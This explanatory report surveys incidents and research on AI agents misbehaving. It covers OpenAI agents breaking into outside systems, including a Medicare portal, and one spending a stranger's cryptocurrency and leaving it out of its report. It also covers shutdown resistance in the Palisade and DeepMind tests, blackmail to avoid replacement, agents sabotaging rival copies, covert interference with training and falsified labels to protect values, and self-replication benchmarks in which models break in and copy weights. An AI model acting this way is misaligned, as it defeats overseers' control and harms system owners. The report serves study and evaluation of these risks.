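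The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. They had little choice, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Sol made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often wrote from the point of view of the agent it was describing. They found no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. These weaknesses affect claims about motives and attitudes more than the counts of agents and messages, which the investigators could check against the records.

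OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this influenced judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their main claims.

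In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that would give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. This could fill some of the gaps in what is known about training. But Apollo will see only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

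### Whether the case was a freak

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also stresses that the agents ran without the protections in its public products, which include standing instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests, and a second model that reviews risky actions. The company later built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. Adding the instructions and software normally used in its products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold.

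This is a serious argument against reading the July attack as a forecast of what ChatGPT will do, but the result is preliminary, and OpenAI's reports give no absolute rate. If agents misbehaved in 1% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one run in 10,000. More importantly, developers remove safeguards on purpose to find out what a new model can do, so the newest models run with the fewest protections during internal testing. An accident there can harm outsiders just as much as one in a public product.

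A break-in in Australia tests the claim that such a break-in requires an unusual combination of conditions. On 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports that the agent also accessed three other systems.

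Nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, and published accounts describe no group of agents urging it on. As in the May and July cases, an obstacle stood between the agent and the information it was looking for. The case shows that an ordinary research question can lead to a break-in. It does not contradict OpenAI's claims about its public products, because this agent, like those in July, ran without the usual safeguards.

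The delay in reporting the break-in was longer than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, but told Services Australia, the agency responsible, only on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It wrote to an email address for public tips, and the agency did not notice the message until the following afternoon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but the matter did not come up. In October the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. He said that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*. He also said that OpenAI had reported a later break-in, in New South Wales, within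 48 hours.

More cases emerged that month. By 1 October, OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that broke into live systems to get public data they had to look up. Another model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. The omission may not have been deliberate, but a person relying on the report would not have known about the spending.

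California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. The figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the Hugging Face incident thoroughly and that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer faces. The Anthropic and Google incidents support the second point, but they do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

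Eighty losses of control in billions of runs would be fewer than one in every ten million. That rate supports OpenAI's view that such behaviour is very rare in any single run, though it counts only the cases OpenAI has found. A company working at this scale should still expect dozens of incidents, and calling each one an outlier does little to prevent further ones.

What outsiders know about these incidents depends largely on what the companies choose to disclose. Australia's government has accepted all the recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare break-in, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. It also plans to create a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose penalties.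 OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of break-ins by their agents.

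## Resisting shutdown and taking resources: what tests have shown

In controlled tests, researchers can rerun an agent under changed conditions to find out why it behaved as it did. The outside investigators could not do this with the agents that sought login details and control of machines when they attacked Hugging Face. Controlled tests can also distinguish a model's capability (what it can do when told to) from its propensity (what it tends to do without being told).

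### A maths test with an off switch

Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave models a series of maths problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message saying that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model that let the script run could not finish the series. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got round the script and kept working on the problems.

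*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports the results of the first version, from May 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports the results of a later version with 13 models.

| Version | Instruction about shutdown | How often models resisted |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | o3: 79 of 100 runs |
| First | "allow yourself to be shut down" | o3: 7 of 100 runs |
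| Later | None | o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4: between 88% and 95% |
| Later | Comply with shutdown | GPT-5: 0%; o3: 2%; Grok 4: 72% |
| Later | Comply even if this interrupts the task | Grok 4: 67% |
| Later | Shutdown takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | Grok 4: 2% |

In the first version, Claude and Gemini models nearly always allowed the shutdown. Thorstad is not surprised by the high rates of resistance without an instruction, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. Grok 4's 72% is harder to dismiss, since the instruction was clear enough for GPT-5 and o3 to follow.

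Chin reports a very different figure, about 90%, for Grok 4 under the strongest wording. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Palisade sometimes put its instructions in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The two figures may therefore come from different placements. If so, the position of an instruction can matter as much as its wording.

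In December 2025 Palisade moved the test to a robot. Chin reports that instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance without eliminating it.

### The same test with clearer instructions

The DeepMind researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. The shutdown warning arrived with the third problem. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's.

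| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Notice that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with a reminder to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

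In the other 93% of runs, Gemini often tried only to save its work or submit its answers early, without sabotaging the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown under any of the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. Zero failures in 500 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

The successful instruction both ranked shutdown above the task and explained what complying meant in practice. Palisade's own clarified wordings worked less well when the DeepMind researchers tried them, so the practical explanation may have helped. The researchers added the reason for the shutdown to an instruction that had already eliminated resistance, so their result shows only that the threat of replacement did not bring resistance back. It does not support Thorstad's claim that giving models the reason eliminated resistance too.

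When Gemini disobeyed, it typically wrote that it had to finish the task or at least keep its progress. It also questioned whether the warning was part of the real challenge in 33% of the disobedient runs without a shutdown instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number of disobedient runs that followed a plain notice. In the discussion below *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a commenter argues that a pupil told to give up their pen if someone tries to take it during a quiz would not hide the pen. One of the researchers replies that an escape room is a closer comparison, because a voice announcing that the game will end if you take the key sounds like another puzzle. Both comparisons are partly convincing. Gemini's doubt about whether the warning was real explains why it disobeyed, but 16% disobedience after a plain notice is still a high failure rate for an off switch.

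### What the dispute is about

The DeepMind researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance and that the test is too noisy to reveal any drive to survive. Palisade's own explanation, as Chin summarises it, is that training on maths and coding rewards models mainly for correct final answers, which may teach them to work around obstacles. In both explanations, the models were mostly trying to finish the task.

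Under the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent resists shutdown because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, so an agent that has already finished has no reason to resist. The DeepMind control, in which every model accepted shutdown after submitting its answers, fits that prediction. The result is evidence against the models having survival as a final goal, but it doesn't show whether they would seek survival as a means to finish a task.

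In the discussion, one of the researchers distinguishes a narrow version of convergence from a general one. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model's current task. In the general version, training has made the model preserve itself in any situation. He thinks the narrow version is enough to explain the results. His critic replies that a model that works out afresh in every task that staying on is useful would be as dangerous as one with a permanent drive to preserve itself. The researcher disagrees because, in the narrow case, people could write limits into the instructions and state that the limits take priority over the task.

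Their disagreement is therefore about whether agents keep to written limits. In the maths test they did, but that test lasted only a few steps. Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 to stay within its task lost much of its effect within three turns. The researcher's answer looks sound for short tasks, but much less so for an agent that has been working for a day.

Thorstad gives further reasons not to treat Palisade's results as a sign of catastrophe: the models caused no significant harm, a single task cannot support a broad conclusion, and the resistance came largely from Grok 4. The last point holds only when the models have been told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, models from two companies resisted in at least 88% of runs, and few people who give an agent a task think to include one.

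### Blackmail in a fictional company

In "Agentic Misalignment", a June 2025 study, Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. According to Chin, each model had an ordinary business task and access to the firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown.

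The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways out, and they had seen nothing like this in real use. A direct instruction not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behaviour, but models sometimes still did what the instruction explicitly prohibited. This result can't be compared with the 0% and 2% in Palisade's test, because the instruction in that test was to accept shutdown.

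The drive to finish a task does not explain all of these results. In one variant, the models had no explicit goal and read that their replacement would have exactly the same goals as they did. Most still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study quoted in a comment on the DeepMind post. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others did not believe that the replacement would share their goals. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. Of all the shutdown results, this one gives the most support to the idea that models value their own survival, but the support is thin because a model that cared only about its work would also resist if it distrusted its successor.

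Anthropic later offered a different explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that when the model was put in an unfamiliar role, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. It had probably learned those expectations from science fiction.

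They have some experimental support. In a related scenario, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude. The researchers also trained an experimental model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

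The second result does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Chin also reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning, which counts against the view that it was only playing a part. That evidence is also limited, since a model's statements about what it believes can mislead, as they did with Mythos 5. Even if role-play explains the behaviour, an agent with a working email account would still send the threat.

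### Disabling rivals and taking resources

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test in which nobody threatened the agents with shutdown. The paper presents the test as preparation for a time when many agents share the same code and markets. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language (Go, Rust or TypeScript). None of them knew at first that the others existed, and the researchers watched them for four hours.

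Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* quotes Anthropic as saying that all the models tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly stopped one another's programs and planted harmful code disguised as a rival's work. Some of that code could copy itself, but it was not a copy of the model. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* reports that in other runs an agent recognised the conflict and asked a person to step in. These accounts give no rates, so it is unclear how common this better outcome was.

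The behaviour fits instrumental convergence, since each agent removed a threat to its work and kept control of the machine it needed. Conflicting instructions explain it just as well, because at most one of the three agents could succeed. An agent that sees its work disappear also has some reason to suspect interference, but these agents had no reason to think the interference was malicious and no permission to retaliate.

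The agents on OpenAI's message board helped one another, sometimes to their own disadvantage, while these copies of a single model fought. The tasks probably explain the difference. An OpenAI agent could pass its test without making another fail, but these agents had different target languages, and only one could succeed. Researchers could check this by giving the three agents the same target language or telling them about one another at the start. Anthropic's test is more relevant to ordinary use than the blackmail scenario, because two departments can easily give agents incompatible jobs. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic designed the test to mirror behaviour it had already observed in real deployments.

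A team affiliated with Alibaba reported that its ROME agent began mining cryptocurrency unprompted during training, which looks even closer to the theory. Mining turns computing power into money, and both are on Bostrom's list of useful resources. But the case supports his thesis only if the money served some further goal. An OpenAI model that spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet needed the funds for its coding task. ROME's purpose is much harder to see, especially since mining uses up computing power that the agent could have used for its task.

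During reinforcement learning, an agent may also do something strange just because it is trying out different actions. The case would be good evidence of resource-seeking if the agent mined more often when extra money or computing power helped it earn its reward, and stopped when neither did. A team can't establish this from an incident it notices during training. The incident does show that an agent can divert its developer's machines to a use nobody chose, which is a practical problem whatever the cause.

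### What newer models do

Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test, according to Chin. How reassuring this is depends on how Anthropic achieved it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma did equally well with a small fraction of the data.

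Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was almost zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The low scores of later Claude models are more informative because Anthropic didn't train them on such scenarios. However, the blackmail scenario has been public since 2025, so a newer model may recognise it.

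In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new failures. In one fictional project, a team planned to train a model in a way that would remove its ability to report on itself. The agent running the work had already objected and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most sometimes blocked or changed the work and told the team. Gemini acted similarly covertly as a personal agent facing shutdown.

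Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures and adjusted them using particular models, so the rates should not be used to rank companies. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that never sabotages in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time. Gemini suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, but it acted covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so suspicion explains little of the difference.

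Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the theory's prediction that agents will protect their goals from change. A model had to grade records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, for example to help with a mass surveillance system. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers kept the records the same and changed only the sentence describing how a developer would use the labels.

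When told that "non-compliant" examples would teach future models not to behave this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its answers. When told that "compliant" examples would do this instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. Models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1.1% to 14.4% of answers in the first condition, but the refusals were of a kind that matters particularly to Claude models.

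Confusion can't easily explain so large a change, since the records and the grading rule were the same. Clear instructions do help here too. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate in the first condition to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. But even with an explicit option to abstain, Claude Opus 4.8 gave false labels in 16.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%.

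These models were protecting a tendency to refuse what they saw as wrong, which many people would want them to keep. Only some of them wrote as if their own future were at stake. The behaviour is still what Bostrom called goal-content integrity. A developer who accidentally trained a harmful tendency into a model would find it just as hard to remove if the model falsified the labels.

Lynch and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent was coercing a real person, not a fictional executive, but we can't tell from one incident why it chose to do so.

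### How to tell the explanations apart

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe was said to have signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such stories persuaded many scientists. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see the same weaknesses in studies of AI scheming. They argue that these studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, use vague theories and describe AI in language that assumes human motives, but they do not claim that the danger is imaginary.

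Some prompts did contain heavy cues. In some tests, Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, told OpenAI's o1 that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Chin reports that o1 tried to disable its oversight in about 5% of those tests and in under 1% without the strong wording, so the cue accounted for most of the behaviour but not all of it. The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal applies less to Palisade, which ran its test many times and varied the instruction.

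A shutdown order conflicts with an unfinished task by its nature, so researchers can't remove the conflict and still test the theory. They can change one part of it at a time. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Change | The model only wants to finish its task | The model values its own survival | The model misunderstands the instructions | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | No resistance in three models |
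| Shutdown clearly has priority | Falls if obedience matters more | Falls if obedience matters more | Resistance stops | 2% or less in Palisade's later test, apart from the disputed figure for Grok 4; none at DeepMind |
| A trusted successor will finish the task | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Little change | Most models still resorted to blackmail, but some distrusted the successor |
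| Shutdown becomes permanent, with the same loss to the task | Little change | Resistance increases | Little change | More resistance at Palisade, none at DeepMind |

Researchers have studied the second change most, but it separates the explanations least, because a model could obey a clear order whatever its motive for resisting had been. The third and fourth changes separate them better. The two results for permanent shutdown may not conflict, because the DeepMind researchers combined the threat with their clearest instruction, which could have hidden a weak preference for survival. A better test would combine the threat with a moderately clear instruction, so that some models still resist and the rate of resistance can rise or fall. To test the role-play explanation, researchers could also change the AI's name and make the setting more or less like fiction, while keeping the incentives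 the same.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) switched 12 features of 11 test environments on and off at random and ran 23 models more than 600,000 times. Six features were strategic, such as a threat to the model's continued operation or a conflict between its aims and people's. The other six, such as the date in the scenario or an explicit instruction to behave, should not affect a purely strategic agent's incentives. Each group explained about half of the changes in behaviour.

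UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that the split depends on which features the researchers chose. The individual effects are more informative. A goal conflict multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, although strategic features as a whole did not become more important with capability. Incentives therefore affect how current models behave, but a sentence in the instructions can have about as large an effect.

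*Why Did My Model Do That?* calls changes to the prompt or environment by far the most effective way to test a motive, but warns that it may be unclear what a change has altered. For example, telling a model that its successor shares its aims is meant to remove a reason to resist, but some models in the blackmail study distrusted the claim. Researchers could reduce that problem by conveying the same fact in several ways, such as letting the model watch the successor do the work. They would also need to repeat the test at different points in a long task, since a model that accepts shutdown on the third maths problem may resist it after two days of work.

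## Self-copying: what has been measured

Tests of whether an agent accepts shutdown assume that only one copy of it is running. An agent that has already set up a working copy on someone else's computer can accept shutdown while the copy keeps running. Its operator then has to find that computer and any others the copy has since reached.

A copy is independent only if it has its own model weights. An agent built on Claude or GPT sends every request to the developer's servers, so a hundred copies of its software would all stop if the developer closed the account. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that copying weights is hard for current models, partly because the files are very large and some companies have begun to guard against it. Copying only the agent's software and instructions is much easier. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model,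 so an agent would not need to steal them, and no provider could cut off its copies.

Computer worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s. A conventional worm follows a fixed script, so defenders can stop it by closing the security hole it uses. A worm that carried a capable language model could look for another hole. Estimates of how close current models are to doing this depend on what researchers asked the models to do, what they gave the models and which steps they left out of the tests.

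### Four abilities

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities:

- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies. One task is to open an account with a cloud provider, and another is to pass an identity check with a fabricated document.
- Obtaining the weights: copying them out of a controlled environment, past protections of varying strength.
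- Running a copy: installing the model and its software on a new system. In one task, the copy must then do the same.
- Persisting: keeping access to the new machines and avoiding human control for a long time.

The institute tested these abilities separately, in a sandbox with simulated banks and cloud companies. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and the hardest versions of nine. A pass meant a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a low bar, since a 7% chance of success on each attempt is enough. An agent in the real world might not get ten attempts, because a failed one could alert somebody.

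Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get past more realistic protections around the weights. But some failures did not show a lack of ability, since models sometimes claimed to have finished when they had done nothing, refused because they had noticed they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

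The institute concludes that failure on some of the tasks is evidence that a model can't replicate, but that success on all of them would not prove that it can. Whether failure is evidence depends on the route an agent takes. An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't have to pay for them or show an identity document, and one that copies a public model doesn't have to get past a company's protections. Failing those tasks is therefore reassuring about a closed model that has to rent its computers, but much less so about an open-weight model in the hands of a criminal.

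The success rate on simplified replication tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, which also mentions progress on identity checks. The AI Security Institute cautions that it saw the improvement only in controlled, simplified environments.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark, tested eight models on five tasks, the hardest of which was to copy the agent's code into a neighbouring container (an isolated software environment). The models passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. Because the score rewards speed and economy, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the lowest score despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for the highest after passing only two. The benchmark did not test whether models could obtain computing power,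 which may be the hardest part of self-copying.

### Copying on request

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had crossed a red line by replicating themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%, according to the commentary *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, which found statistical gaps in the research. Each model had ten trials, so the true rates could be between about 19% and 81% for Llama and between about 56% and almost 100% for Qwen.

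The Fudan team then tested 32 AI systems ten times each. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of them replicated themselves at least once. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but did not explain how. They gave it a command line, prompts that helped it plan, and access to a target machine. The target had only basic software, so the system had to work out what was missing and install it. A trial counted as a success if both the copied model and its agent software were running and answered queries.

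Success rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (learned numbers) to 70% for one with 123 billion. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that size was not the only factor, since a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also reached 70%. The smallest successful model could run on a personal computer.

These results conflict less with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's findings than Pan and colleagues claim. The two companies had tested stronger models and found that they could do only a few of the necessary sub-tasks. The Fudan systems already had access to their own weights and a machine to run on, so the experiment mostly measured the third of RepliBench's abilities, running a copy. It shows that by early 2025 models that anyone could download could do this step, but it provides little evidence about whether they could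 have found a machine or kept it.

### Copying under pressure of work

An agent may also copy itself without being asked, because the copies help with its job. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. Each agent ran as one instance of an online service on a cluster (a group of computers managed together by software) and had the tools to add more instances.

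In the first setting, too many requests were arriving, and the agent's instructions were to bring the queue and response times back to a healthy level. They didn't mention copies. Adding instances is what a human engineer would normally do, so the researchers treated copying as a problem only when an agent made more copies than the task required. In the second setting, the instructions made it the agent's "primary mission" to keep its service available, and warned that the cluster might remove instances to save resources. An automatic process then began removing them. These are the shares of the ten runs in which some of the models made too many copies:

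| Model | Too many requests | Instances being removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |

The models that were most restrained in the first setting were among the least restrained in the second, so a single score for a model's tendency to replicate would be misleading. In the second setting, some agents also created a separate deployment of their service that the process removing instances could not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven runs out of ten.

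Zhang and colleagues interpret this as survival pressure overriding restraint. But the agents had been told to keep the service running and take appropriate measures, and nobody had told them that saving resources came first. As in the shutdown tests, an agent pursuing only its assigned task would have behaved the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the first setting with a ban on consuming the cluster's resources. With the ban, o4-mini made copies in 20% of runs, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying. The researchers write that the Claude models all complied, but in their results Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every run. When they added a threat to shut down and replace an agent that failed, o4-mini's rate rose from 20% to 30%. One extra run out of ten is too little to support their conclusion that a threat can make agents disregard constraints.

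Another of their conclusions, that models copy less recklessly when they reason first, is also shaky in the second setting. It rests on a risk score for Qwen3-32B of 0.85 without reasoning and 0.70 with it. The score is the rate of successful copying multiplied by the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one of which is the rate of overuse. Without reasoning, the model overused resources in 40% of runs, so its score can be at most 0.70, not the reported 0.85. With reasoning, it overused resources more often, in 70% of runs.

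These copies were extra instances inside a cluster whose operator could delete them all, and the weights of the closed models never left their developers' servers. The study is best read as evidence that agents take more of a shared resource than they need, and that a small change to the job can affect which agents do this.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research published the first test, to its knowledge, in which models broke into a machine and then installed a complete copy of a model on it. Air and colleagues gave each agent a single prompt to break into a named server and set up a working model there. No one approved its commands or helped it. The server had the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need. The researchers had planted one easy weakness in it and left out the defences a company would normally use, such as intrusion-detection software.

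Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they can't copy them. Air and colleagues therefore gave these models the files of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, to install. The headline figure of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to spreading another company's model, and only the Qwen models in the test replicated themselves.

| Model | What it installed | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
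|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what models can do, but it hides a large difference in how often they refuse. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused in four of 40.

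The Claude models improved at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained full control in 35 of its 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. This partly answers the objection that the targets were too easy, because easy targets can explain why the models broke in so often but not why the newer model was so much better at the later steps.

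Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% against a second target and 6% against a third. In a separate demonstration, they started the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human input. Each machine held the address of the next, so the model never had to search the internet for targets.

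In *Live Science*'s article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet, one of the outside experts asked about the test, said that the new element was "the trajectory". Other researchers have continued in that direction. *Import AI 467* (Jack Clark, 2026) describes a prototype from researchers at the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. It runs its model on the GPUs of the computers it reaches and uses the model to work out how to infect more.

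### Television boxes

Few computers on the internet have GPUs large enough for these models, so Anthropic studied whether a model could run on cheap household devices. It published the study, "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", on 12 October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes and connected them. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4 26B, so they divided the model among all 15. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, 100,000 tokens of reasoning, which a fast server might produce in minutes, would take about three days.

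Other experiments tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar equipment. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. When each generation passed notes about its successes and failures to the next, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Setup took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

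Only one of the open-weight models that Anthropic tested completed the whole cycle of finding a device, entering it, setting up there and moving on. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight test devices in four of five runs, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian press report. The devices were software imitations, and the researchers had left an entrance open so that the model didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 is also far too big to run on a television box. It ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic. If that is correct, this was again one model spreading another, and switching off the server would have stopped the spread.

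The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but struggle to complete the sequence. Anthropic's warning is therefore a forecast that these models will manage it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a swarm of such copies could be ready within six to 12 months. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the open ones it tested, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work. It is also extrapolating from separate steps to a complete cycle, and in Palisade's test a model could be excellent at one step and very poor at the next.

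### How fast copies could multiply

Palisade put the upper bound on the spread of its agents at about 13,000 copies in 12 hours, starting from one. That would take 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes, which is close to the average of 54 minutes per step in the demonstration across three continents.

The bound assumes that every attempt succeeds. If some attempts fail, but failures take as long as successes and each copy makes one attempt every 53 minutes, the number of copies grows on average by a factor of (1 + success rate) every 53 minutes.

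| Success rate per attempt | Copies after 12 hours | Copies after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,000 | 170 million |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B, first target) | 51 | 2,600 |
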